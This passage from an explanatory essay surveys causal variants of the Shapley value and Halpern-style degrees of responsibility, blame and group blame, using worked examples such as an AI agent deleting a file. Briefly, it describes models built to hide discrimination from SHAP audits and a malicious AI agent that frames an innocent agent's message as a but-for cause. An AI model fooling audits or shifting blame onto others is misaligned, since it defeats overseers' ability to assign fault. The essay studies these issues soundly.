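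Many methods condition on a feature instead of intervening on it, which means they predict the unknown features from the observed one. Here conditioning also gives 1/4 each, but it cannot distinguish copying from a common cause. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates this with a business whose profits depend on ice cream sales. A hidden factor drives both sales and shark attacks, so they always rise and fall together. A good month again means a gain of 1/2 over the average, and conditioning gives the high number of shark attacks 1/4, which is half the credit. Intervening gives it 0, because setting the number of attacks would not change sales.

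### Inputs that never occur together

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues argued that both ways of handling related features have problems. Varying inputs separately means running the model on impossible cases. In the coin example, finding the worth of X requires the model's output for X = 1 and Y = 0, which never occur together. Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give the example of census records, where the method can combine "never married" with "husband".

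A model has learned little about such cases, and its behaviour there may be irrelevant to the prediction the analyst wants to explain. A model can also be designed to mislead. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs SHAP generates, so SHAP's explanations made them look fair.

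Conditioning avoids impossible inputs but requires a separate probability distribution for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. It can also credit a feature the model never uses, as in the shark attack example. Some researchers welcome this because it can reveal that a model is using a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. But the analyst must decide which features to include, and Kumar and colleagues showed that adding an exact copy of one feature changes the credit given to the rest. They concluded that fixing these faults would require causal reasoning.

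More recent work on correlated features shows that the problem with separate variation is worse than this. A model that reads only X has the same outputs as the coin model in every case that can occur, but X now gets 1/2 and Y gets 0. Both models fit the data equally well, so which one training produces, and therefore the credit, may depend on chance.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. A ranking of features is faithful if it matches the feature importances in the trained model, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete if it orders every pair of features. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite ways. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between models, so no ranking can have all three properties. Caraker and colleagues checked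 the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

One example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. When the model is trained 20 times with only the random seed changed, SHAP can rank income as the most important factor in about half the runs and the debt ratio in the rest, so an applicant's official reason for refusal could depend on the seed. A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68 per cent.

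Caraker and colleagues do not blame the Shapley value, which SHAP computes correctly for each model. They recommend averaging over at least 25 trained models and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable. Conditioning does not avoid the theorem when features have equal causal effects, but giving up completeness seems a small loss there, since a tie is the right answer. The problem is more serious for anyone who wants to learn about applicants from such shares, because a share that changes with the random seed describes one trained model, not the applicants.

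### Intervening on the causes

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, apply the Shapley value to outcomes in the world as well as to a model's outputs. One of their examples is a streaming company that wants to know how much sales calls, discounts and reported bugs each contribute to keeping customers. The worth of a set of variables is the expected outcome when an intervention sets them to their actual values, as in the second row of the table. They call the results do-Shapley values and prove that no other measure satisfies four conditions:

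- The contributions add up to the effect of setting all the variables.
- A variable gets 0 if setting it never affects the outcome, whichever other variables have been set.
- Two variables get the same amount if setting either has the same effect in every such context.
- For each group of variables, the members' contributions add up to roughly the effect of setting that group. "Roughly" means that the contributions minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over all groups.

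The last condition replaces additivity, which Kumar and colleagues also doubted, arguing that adding two games together has little meaning. The new condition is easier to understand because it makes the contributions the best simple summary of many effects, though that summary can still be poor. In the coin example, setting X alone changes the output by 1/2, but its contribution in the summary is 1/4. This happens whenever one cause can substitute for another, so the summary is least informative for overdetermined outcomes.

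To calculate these values without experiments, an analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram showing which variables directly affect which others and where hidden common causes may lie. Jung and colleagues prove that ordinary data are then enough if no chain of hidden common causes links a variable to something it directly affects, and none reaches the outcome. In simulations with three different graphs, their estimator's rankings had correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 with the true do-Shapley ranking, while the rankings from conditioning had correlations of −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52. Because the do-Shapley values served as the truth, the simulations show that the estimator works and that conditioning measures something else, but not which quantity should be called causal contribution.

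### Putting causes first

Frye and colleagues kept efficiency, the null player condition and additivity but dropped symmetry. They argue that if one feature fully determines another, an analyst may want to give all the credit to the cause, but symmetry requires an even split between features that carry the same information. Without symmetry, the analyst can give some joining orders more weight than others, or exclude some entirely. The third row of the table excludes every order in which an effect precedes its cause.

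In the deleted file example, suppose again that the operator always copies the developer's default into the system prompt. With interventions, the Shapley values remain 2/3 for the user and 1/6 each for the developer and the operator, because setting either permission is still enough for the agent to obey the user. If the developer must join before the operator, three orders remain: U, D, O; D, U, O; and D, O, U. The developer makes the difference in one of them and the user in two, so the developer gets 1/3, the user still gets 2/3 and the operator gets nothing.

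This approach needs less causal knowledge than do-Shapley because a partial ordering is enough. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to join before all other features, such as education and marital status, and specified no other ordering. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but under this ordering it received the largest value of any feature, about 3 per cent of the model's accuracy. Most of its predictive value had originally gone to features that it helps to predict, such as occupation and hours worked.

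However, the credit each feature gets depends heavily on which orders the analyst chooses. Frye and colleagues also describe the opposite rule, under which effects join before causes and the most immediate cause gets the credit. In the coin example, this rule gives Y the whole gain and X nothing. The causal facts are the same under either rule, so the difference in credit comes from whether the analyst is interested in root causes or immediate ones. Frye and colleagues also still condition instead of intervening, so if the analyst knows of no causal order between shark attacks and ice cream sales, shark attacks keep their 1/4.

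### What would have happened in the same case

Interventional values have another weakness as a measure of what caused a particular event, because they average over everyone. Lee and colleagues imagine that Alice has a flu shot and then catches flu. Of the whole population, 90 per cent would catch flu only without the shot, 9 per cent would not catch it either way, and 1 per cent would catch it either way. One person in ten has the shot. The risk with the shot is 0.01 and the average risk is 0.82, so the shot's interventional value is −0.81. This is a fair description of what flu shots do. But Alice fell ill despite having the shot, so she must belong to the 1 per cent who would catch flu either way, and the shot made no difference to her.

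Lee and colleagues therefore define counterfactual Shapley values. They replace the actual values of a set of features with values drawn from the population, keep the unobserved facts about the case fixed, and calculate how much the outcome changes. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to this change across all orders of adding features to the set. Under this method, Alice's shot gets 0. Because the method also replaces several features together, it can give credit to rain and a sprinkler when both have wet the grass, even though either one alone would have been enough.

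A test of the counterfactual method used image classifiers that recognised coloured digits. Every zero in the dataset was white, so changing the hue could not alter an image of a zero. For a standard classifier, interventional values still gave hue some credit on these images. The counterfactual method gave a range of possible values for hue's credit, and for these images the range always included 0.

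The result was a range because these values depend on what would have happened to the same individual under other conditions, which nobody can observe. Lee and colleagues prove that, when all variables are binary and every combination of them can occur, observational data alone do not rule out any counterfactual Shapley value. The analyst needs experiments, which may only narrow the range, or assumptions about the mechanism. Of the four causal variants discussed here, the counterfactual Shapley value best fits the question of what caused a particular event, but it also requires the most causal knowledge.

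### Effects that distort the credit of their causes

A different error arises when a model predicts a cause from its effects, as in medical diagnosis. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose G depends on the carbohydrates C in the breakfast, on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) and on random noise U:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U.

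Breakfast has no effect on diabetes, and knowing its size alone doesn't help predict diabetes. Yet under ordinary Shapley values, computed by conditioning, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes. With a glucose reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is over 95 per cent if breakfast size, C, is 20 and under 4 per cent if C is 60, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Glucose is a collider, meaning that its two causes, breakfast and diabetes, become associated once its value is known.

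The negative value correctly describes a well-trained model, whose risk estimate falls if someone raises the breakfast entry and leaves the glucose entry alone. It is a mistake to read the value as a fact about diabetes. In another of Martin and Haufe's examples, the same effect reverses the sign for a real cause. A high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley value is negative because it also helps to explain high blood sugar.

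Martin and Haufe propose to intervene on the features that have already joined and merely observe the one that joins next. In their cc-Shapley values, short for "causal context", feature Xⱼ adds to a set S the amount

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

where do(S) means that an intervention has set the features in S. Setting glucose by intervention breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so a glucose level fixed in this way gives breakfast nothing to explain. Breakfast gets 0, and a high body mass index once again counts towards diabetes.

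The method requires the full causal graph and assumes no hidden common causes. Its values need not add up to the total, so they are no longer shares in the strict sense. It also still gives glucose credit for diabetes, although glucose is an effect of the disease. Martin and Haufe allow this on purpose because they want to identify informative features. They object that do-Shapley gives both breakfast and glucose 0, but 0 is the correct answer for both when the question is what contributed to the patient's diabetes.

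### Credit for a feature that made no difference

Even after all four repairs, credit shares remain open to the criticism that irrelevant features can get more credit than relevant ones. A feature is irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees that prediction, which amounts to failing the NESS test. Huang and Marques-Silva showed in 2024 that this can happen, and Caraker and colleagues mention their result among the known limits of SHAP.

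An example with two independent features, A and B, shows how this happens. Each is on or off with equal probability. If A is on, the model outputs 1 whatever B is. If A is off, it outputs 0 when B is on and 4 when B is off. When both are on, the output is 1. Switching A off would then change the output to 0, while switching B off would change nothing, so A is the only but-for cause.

The average output is (1 + 1 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1.5. If A joins first, the expected output falls from 1.5 to 1, and B then adds nothing. If B joins first, the expected output falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and A then raises it to 1. A's contributions of −1/2 and +1/2 average to 0, and B's contributions of 0 and −1 average to −1/2. These averages are their Shapley values, so B gets all the credit.

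Adding causal knowledge does not change the shares. Because the features are independent and affect only the output, do-Shapley, counterfactual Shapley and cc-Shapley values all equal the ordinary Shapley values. A and B have no causal order, so there is no reason to exclude either joining order. Lee and colleagues discuss such cancellation and suggest reporting the variance of a feature's contributions alongside their average. The variance would make it clear that A matters, but B's share would still be −1/2.

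Braham and van Hees's count gives A a share of 1 and B a share of 0, because the sets that guarantee an output of 1 are {A} and {A, B}, and only A is necessary in either set. Their count concerns the actual output, whereas the Shapley values divide the half point by which that output fell short of the average.

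## The view that responsibility should be read off a causal model

In the example with features A and B, it was clear before any averaging that only A made a difference to the output. Chockler and Halpern (2004) use facts of this kind to grade causes in *Responsibility and Blame*. Their degree of responsibility does not divide a total among players.

### Actual causes

Their grades are based on Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, which keeps the but-for test but lets the modeller apply it under a contingency, a set of imagined changes to other variables. Suppose that Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No single vote is a but-for cause of the victory. But if five voters had switched to Mr G, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the six remaining votes would have been decisive. Each of the 11 votes is therefore an actual cause.

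Without some limit on contingencies, Billy's throw would count as a cause of the bottle breaking, because it would have mattered if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl therefore require that, if the candidate cause keeps its actual value, the outcome still happens under the contingency, even when the modeller returns any of the variables outside the contingency to their actual values. Chockler and Halpern apply this requirement to a model with separate variables for each throw and each hit. If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if Billy does. Suzy's throw meets the requirement, but Billy's fails it because his rock never actually hit the bottle. Returning that variable to its actual value leaves the bottle whole even though Billy throws.

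Halpern and Pearl's definition has three versions. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues explain the first revision, from 2005, with an example. A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire it, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. The original version counts A's loading as a cause, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 version also requires that the prisoner still die if only some of those changes occur. If only C's action changes, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

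Halpern's 2015 version lets the modeller hold other variables only at their actual values, but several events can together form a cause. In the deleted file example, each permission is a cause under the first two versions, while under the 2015 version the two permissions are parts of one joint cause, because removing both would have prevented the deletion.

### The degree of responsibility

An event that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For a cause, the degree is

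dr = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the event. The table compares this with the Shapley shares obtained by treating the acts performed as players.

| Case | k | Degree of responsibility | Sum of degrees in the case | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote, each vote | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 vote, each vote for the winner | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
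| Tree trunk, each walker | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3 |
| Deleted file, the user's request | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Deleted file, each permission | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/6 |

The degrees do not add up to 1 and are not meant to. In a 6–5 vote, for example, each of the six winning voters could have changed the result by voting the other way. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use these degrees to investigate accidents involving teams of AI agents and robots, and stress that each figure is a degree of responsibility for the outcome, not a share of it.

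The degree of responsibility measures how much backup an event had. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use it to check whether a system tolerates faults. If any one of three components is enough to keep a system working, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system survives the failure of any two. A component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure. In the deleted file example, the user has a degree of 1 because withholding the request would have saved the file. The developer has a degree of 1/2 because withholding the default permission would have saved it only if one other thing, the operator's permission, had also been different.

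The main attraction of the view is that each degree of responsibility corresponds to a particular set of changes that an investigator can describe and sometimes test. Du and Chen's system re-runs a recorded incident with the suspected cause removed, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin. The re-run is exact if every component can repeat its behaviour. Otherwise the result is a statistical estimate. The developer's Shapley share of 1/6 is an average over several hypothetical situations, so no single re-run could test it.

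### The degree of blame

The degree of responsibility takes the facts of the case and the workings of the world as known. People usually act without knowing them, so Chockler and Halpern define a second quantity, the degree of blame. It is the degree of responsibility that an act could be expected to have, given the agent's beliefs before acting:

db = Σₛ Pr(s) · dr(s).

The sum runs over the situations s that the agent considers possible. Pr(s) is the probability the agent gives to s, and dr(s) is the act's degree of responsibility for the outcome if s is the true situation.

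Ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which is which. The one with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who fires the live bullets while certain they are blanks has a degree of responsibility of 1 but a degree of blame of 0.

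Suppose the user who asked for the file to be deleted thought there was only a 10% chance that deletion was permitted. The request's degree of responsibility is 1 if deletion was permitted and 0 if it was not, because the file would then survive. The user's degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, although the request's actual degree of responsibility was 1.

Blame can also exceed responsibility. Suppose the developer was certain that a user would ask and thought the operator was as likely to give permission as not. The default's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if the operator gave permission and 1 if not, so the developer's degree of blame is 3/4. Since the operator did give permission, the actual degree of responsibility is 1/2.

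### The cost of acting otherwise

Neither quantity takes account of what else the agent could have done, or at what cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add both. For an act a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, let

δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)),

which is how much likelier a makes the outcome. If c(a) and c(a′) are the costs of the two acts, the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

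δ · [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N.

The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any available alternative gives. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. In one example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but the cost of the alternative can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

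δ is 0.1 for the user who expected a one in ten chance of success. If keeping the file would have cost 4 units more than asking for its deletion, and N is 10, the user's blameworthiness is 0.1 × (10 − 4)/10 = 0.06.

The formula applies to one outcome at a time. Suppose six people are about to die, and an agent can pull a lever that has a 0.8 probability of saving the sixth but cannot save the other five. An agent who does nothing is not blameworthy for the first five deaths but, ignoring cost, has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth.

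Overdetermination is a problem here. A developer who was certain that the user would ask for the deletion and the operator would permit it has a blameworthiness of 0, because withholding the default permission would not have changed the probability of the deletion. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame for the same developer is 1/2.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which fishermen exhaust a fish stock and each justifiably expected the others to overfish. Each fisherman has a low degree of blameworthiness, but the group, treated as a single agent, has a degree close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measures might help to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern later used the Shapley value to divide group blame. Mu and Najib's *Counterfactual Reasoning for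 Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to divide responsibility among agents who act at random.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the agent would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. They regard causation, blameworthiness and intention as the three components of moral responsibility, but do not combine them into one number.

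### Beckers's definition

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) proposes a definition of moral responsibility that also covers agents who knew the outcome would happen anyway. An agent in control of an act is responsible for an outcome if the act meets two conditions.

- Causal condition: the act caused the outcome.
- Epistemic condition: the agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

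The second half of the epistemic condition responds to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, each certain that the other will shoot. Neither believes that holding fire would make the death less likely, so neither would be responsible if responsibility required that belief. Beckers finds that result unacceptable. Under the new definition, both are responsible because each could have avoided being a cause without making the death more likely.

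The first half is a response to Braham and van Hees's 2012 theory that responsibility depends on whether the agent could have been less likely to cause the outcome. Beckers imagines an assassin who can turn on a switch that makes a bomb certain to explode. If the assassin leaves it off, the bomb will explode only if a second assassin turns on another switch, which has a probability of 0.6. Because of the wiring, turning the first switch on causes the explosion only if the second assassin does nothing (probability 0.4), while leaving it off counts as a cause if the second assassin acts (probability 0.6). Turning the switch on therefore makes the first assassin less likely to be a cause, but it raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. Braham and van Hees's condition would excuse this assassin, which is plainly wrong.

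For the causal condition, Beckers uses a modified NESS test. The version in Braham and van Hees's theory links acts to outcomes with a single equation, so it cannot represent a case where the first bullet makes the victim fall and the second therefore misses. Applying the test to each link in a chain of causes solves this problem. But if the first assassin holds fire and the second kills the victim, this version counts holding fire as a cause of the death, because it allowed the second bullet to hit. Beckers's "counterfactual NESS" test therefore also requires that there be an alternative to the act that would not have caused the outcome along the same chain or any part of it. Shooting would have killed the victim through part of the chain, so holding fire is not a cause.

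Beckers also rejects Halpern's 2015 version of actual causation. Suppose that in the earlier shooting, C fires only because B does not. The 2015 version then counts A's loading as part of a cause of the death, although nobody fired the gun that A loaded. The appendix to *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* adds an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, in which a gang leader orders the gang to join in a murder. They all shoot at once, and any one shot would have been enough to kill the victim, but under the 2015 version only the leader is a cause of the death.

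That verdict depends on using one variable for both the leader's order and the leader's shot. If they are separate variables, the modeller can leave the order in place and remove all the shots, which prevents the death. The shots are then a joint cause, and every gang member is part of it. Under the 2005 version, every member is a cause even with the single variable, so the example is not an objection to the degree of responsibility as Chockler and Halpern first defined it.

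Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the amount by which the act raised the probability of the outcome, plus α times any amount by which it raised the probability of causing the outcome. Both increases are measured against the best alternative, and Beckers leaves the weight α open. The user who saw a one in ten chance of success scores 0.1 + 0.1α. The developer who was certain of the deletion scores 0 + α. The developer is more responsible than the user if α is greater than 1/9 and less responsible if it is smaller, so the definition can't rank them until someone chooses α.

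### Only the smallest change counts

Chockler and Halpern's formula depends only on k, the size of the smallest set of changes that would make a vote decisive. It therefore misses some differences between voters, as in Braham and van Hees's committee of five, where member 1 or any three of the other four can pass a proposal. Suppose all five vote in favour. Member 1's vote becomes decisive if two of the others switch. Another member's vote becomes decisive if member 1 and one of the remaining three switch. In both cases k is 2, so all five members have a degree of 1/3, although only member 1 could have passed the proposal alone. Braham and van Hees's count gives 11/23 to member 1 and 3/23 to each of the others, and the Shapley values are 3/5 and 1/10.

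Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and considers several changes to it. One replaces 1/(k + 1) with 1/2ᵏ, so that responsibility falls faster as k rises, but this would not distinguish between the committee members. Another gives variables different weights, so that changing a large shareholder's vote counts as a bigger change than changing a small shareholder's. The modeller has to supply the weights.

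A third option is to count how many of the possible changes make an event decisive. In Halpern's example, one voter casts eight votes for a candidate, a second casts three, and both may split their votes. The original formula gives the second voter a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and would still give 1/2 if that voter had one vote and the first had 1,000. The counting rule gives 3/8, because three of the first voter's eight other possible splits make the second voter decisive.

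The counting rule would solve the committee problem. For each member, there are 15 ways to change one or more of the other four votes. Member 1 is decisive in 11 of them, and each other member is decisive in three. The degrees would therefore be 11/15 and 3/15, in the same ratio as Braham and van Hees's shares. But the rule loses much of the original formula's advantage, because the number no longer describes one set of changes. Like a credit share, it depends on how much weight each hypothetical situation receives. Halpern says he has not explored the rule's implications.

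Another difficulty arises when an agent acts many times. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) observes that an agent's degree of responsibility can fall because its own later actions would also have had to change. An agent can therefore be held less responsible because its policy would have made more mistakes in the hypothetical situation. The paper's replacement measure uses a wider range of actual causes and removes this advantage, but it too has adjustable weights.

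### Which variables, and whose beliefs

The degrees also depend on the model. Merging the two permissions in the deleted file example into one variable raises their degree from 1/2 to 1. Adding variables for the hits raises the degree of Suzy's throw from 1/2 to 1, because the modeller can then hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, which makes the bottle's shattering depend on Suzy's throw.

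Halpern defends this dependence on the model by arguing that people then have to debate which model better describes the world, as they already do in court. This is a good reply when the models disagree about facts, such as whether the agent stops reading at the first permission it finds. It is less convincing when the models describe the same facts at different levels of detail, for example when only one of them merges the permissions. Credit shares have the same weakness, so it is not a reason to prefer them.

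Researchers can remove some of the arbitrariness. Du and Chen prove that an agent's grade in their system does not depend on how the agent divides its output into messages. Halpern allows a contingency only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. It is abnormal for an accurate thrower to miss an intact bottle, so that contingency is excluded and Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. Halpern concedes that a modeller could now deny any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal, but he argues that statistics, law and convention limit the choice. For example, if a seat belt breaks in a crash, the legal standard for seat belts helps determine whether the belt or the force of the crash was abnormal.

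The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a drunk driver who thought an accident unlikely and ran over a pedestrian. Using the driver's own probabilities would assign too little blame, so they recommend whichever probabilities are most appropriate, such as those a careful person would have had. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing of its well-documented dangers. The degree of blame is 0 given the doctor's actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs the doctor should have had.

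Joe's degree of responsibility can also depend on when it is assessed. Chockler and Halpern discuss Joe, who sprays a cornfield with insecticide, and a neighbour, Glenn, who then catches a cold. Two people in ten would catch a cold anyway, and one in ten only because of the spray. Before spraying, Joe's expected degree of responsibility is 1/10. Once Glenn is ill, it is 1/3, because the spray is responsible for one in three colds. If a cold costs $300, Joe owes $30 on the first figure and $100 on the second.

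Even the $100 depends on treating Glenn's level of immunity as fixed, which is a modelling choice. If the modeller may also change his immunity, the spray has a degree of 1/2 even in the cases where Glenn would have caught a cold anyway. The expected degree becomes 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, and Joe owes $200.

Chockler and Halpern reply that different legal theories have used the agent's beliefs before the act, the beliefs the agent should have had, and those after the event. Their definition works with any of these, so the parties can see where they disagree. But it cannot settle the disagreement, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that people will be far from agreeing on what probabilities a reasonable person would assign.

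### Computing the degrees

A computer may have to search through many combinations to find the smallest set of changes. Under the original definition, deciding whether an event is a cause is NP-complete even when every variable has only two values. This means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues prove that the 2005 revision made this decision even harder and also changed the difficulty of computing responsibility and blame.

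These results concern the worst case. In a simple majority vote, subtraction gives k, and a full search may be practical for a model of one incident with a few dozen variables. Du and Chen search exhaustively within the part of the record that led to the accident, and measure how large that part can be before the search takes too long. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* offers a related graded score for models with probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness is much easier to compute because it compares probabilities without searching for causes. The Shapley value is not an easy alternative, because its formula sums over 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions for each player.

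### A causal number with a moral name

If lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to start a forest fire, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although nobody holds lightning responsible in the ordinary sense. Chockler and Halpern also describe a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills a parent. The child has a degree of responsibility of 1 but probably a degree of blame of 0.

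Du and Chen show how a malicious agent could exploit the difference between causing harm and being at fault. The agent issues a harmful command only if an innocent agent's message is present, which makes the innocent message a but-for cause of the harm, with a degree of 1. Their system therefore reports causal involvement separately from culpability, and classes an agent as culpable only if the agent also breached a duty recorded in advance.

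Chockler and Halpern say that they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and that moral judgements need both. They hope their definitions will help clarify moral questions without answering them. On this reading, the degree of responsibility is one input to a judgement, alongside blame, cost and intention. That is a sound defence of the mathematics, but the name will still mislead anyone who sees "responsibility: 1" without the definition.

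The degree of responsibility is 0 whenever the outcome does not occur, so it also cannot express a common kind of responsibility, that of a drunk driver who risks an accident but gets home safely. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues note that most formal definitions share this restriction, and they argue against it for agents who take risks.

"Causal responsibility" is itself ambiguous. Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, distinguish three kinds:

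- Active: the agent's behaviour guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, and the agent could have acted so as to prevent it.
- Passive: the outcome would not have happened if the agent had acted differently and everyone else had acted as they did.
- Contributive: the agent belonged to a group whose actions together produced the outcome, and the group could not have produced it without that agent.

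In the deleted file example, nobody is actively responsible, because the request needed a permission and each permission needed a request. Only the user is passively responsible, but all three parties are contributively responsible. These three kinds of responsibility come from *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023), which introduces the contributive kind because overdetermination, as in the tree trunk example, can prevent the other two from applying. Baier, Funke and Majumdar, in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), also distinguish what players caused from what they knew.

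Getting a number requires choosing a measure as well as one of the three kinds. Mu and Oren compare three measures for each kind, all based on histories, which are the possible sequences of states and actions. The proportional measure is the fraction of histories in which a given property holds. The probabilistic measure weights each history by its probability. The entropy measure, which they introduced in *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), depends on how fast the number of histories with the property grows as histories get longer.

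They give a case where the probabilistic and entropy measures differ. One agent must keep a system in a certain state at every step, and another only once in every hundred steps, with an even chance of success at each step. In the long run, the probability of never failing falls to 0 for both agents, so the probabilistic measure is the same for both tasks. The entropy measure is about 0.5 for the first task and almost 1 for the second, which reflects how much easier the second is.

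Mu and Oren also tested the measures on a repeated game in which two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both receive a reward if they cooperate and a fine if they defect, and each cooperates with probability 0.75 in every round. The measures gave different results for the same behaviour. The proportional and probabilistic measures differ because they weight the same possibilities differently, which is much the same reason that the Penrose measure and the Shapley value differ.

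## The view that credit shares divide responsibility fairly

A hundred fishermen live by a lake. If ten or more of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each expects at least ten others to overfish and concludes that holding back would achieve nothing, so all hundred overfish and the fish die.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern 2019) uses this version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's overfishing case, in which each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0 although the group is plainly to blame. We can't call the fishermen's beliefs unreasonable, since they turned out to be true. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group's blame and use the Shapley value to divide it among the members.

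### Blame for what a group could have done

They first work out how blameworthy each possible group is, which depends on how much less likely its members could have made the outcome by coordinating at an acceptable cost. Fishermen who share no language could have done little and so deserve little blame, but those who could easily have agreed on fines, or installed sensors to monitor catches, deserve much more, whether or not they would have wanted to take those steps.

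Modelling every possible negotiation would be hopeless, so Friedenberg and Halpern represent only the results. Each result is a set of probabilities for what everyone would then do, with a cost to the group that brings it about. They then apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula to groups and situations instead of individuals and acts. If E is the situation as it was, E′ an alternative and φ the bad outcome, the blameworthiness of group G relative to E′ is

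[P(φ in E) − P(φ in E′)] · [N − extra cost to G of E′] / N,

and the group's overall blameworthiness is again the highest value that any alternative open to it gives. A larger group is never less blameworthy than a smaller one inside it, because it could have done whatever the smaller one could.

These figures make up a worth function, and each agent's blame is the agent's Shapley value. Friedenberg and Halpern defend this step with a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young, by which the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one scenario as in another, the agent's own blame is at least as high in the first scenario.

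Additivity is not among these conditions, so Braham and van Hees's objection to it does not apply directly. But the Shapley value is additive, so anyone who accepts the three conditions must also accept additivity.

Suppose three fishermen share a lake where two overfishers are enough to kill the fish. All three overfish, each certain that the others will. One fisherman holding back alone would have changed nothing, so each has a blameworthiness of 0 as a group of one. Any two could have saved the lake by holding back together. If reaching an agreement would have cost 2 units and N is 10, each pair has a blameworthiness of 1 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. The three together also have 0.8, because two of them could have made the same agreement. By symmetry, each fisherman gets 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

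Now suppose that B and C share no language, but A speaks both of theirs. An agreement between B and C would have needed an interpreter, which raises its cost to 8 and lowers that pair's blameworthiness to 0.2. A adds 0.8 by joining B alone or C alone, and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 by joining both. With the usual weights, A's blame is 0.8/6 + 0.8/6 + 0.6/3, or about 0.47, and B and C get about 0.17 each. A took no more fish than the others but was better placed to organise an agreement, which is a sensible reason for some extra blame. A might still object that knowing two languages does not justify almost three times as much blame as B gets.

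Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a seven-member committee that needs four votes to pass a bill. All the members agree that the bill should pass, but five vote against it for outside reasons, such as their constituents' opinions, and it fails. The first member believes that each of the other six has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believes that n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that switching her own vote would cost a further 2,000. Given these beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If switching would cost her only 500, as it would for the otherwise identical second member, the group's blameworthiness would be the same but hers would be 0.120.

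The third member thought social pressure would be less effective and would raise everyone's chance by only 3n points. This lowers the group's blameworthiness to 0.317 but raises her own to 0.079, slightly above the first member's. One member's vote can matter more when the group has fewer good options. The sixth member voted yes and still gets 0.022, because she could have helped pressure the others.

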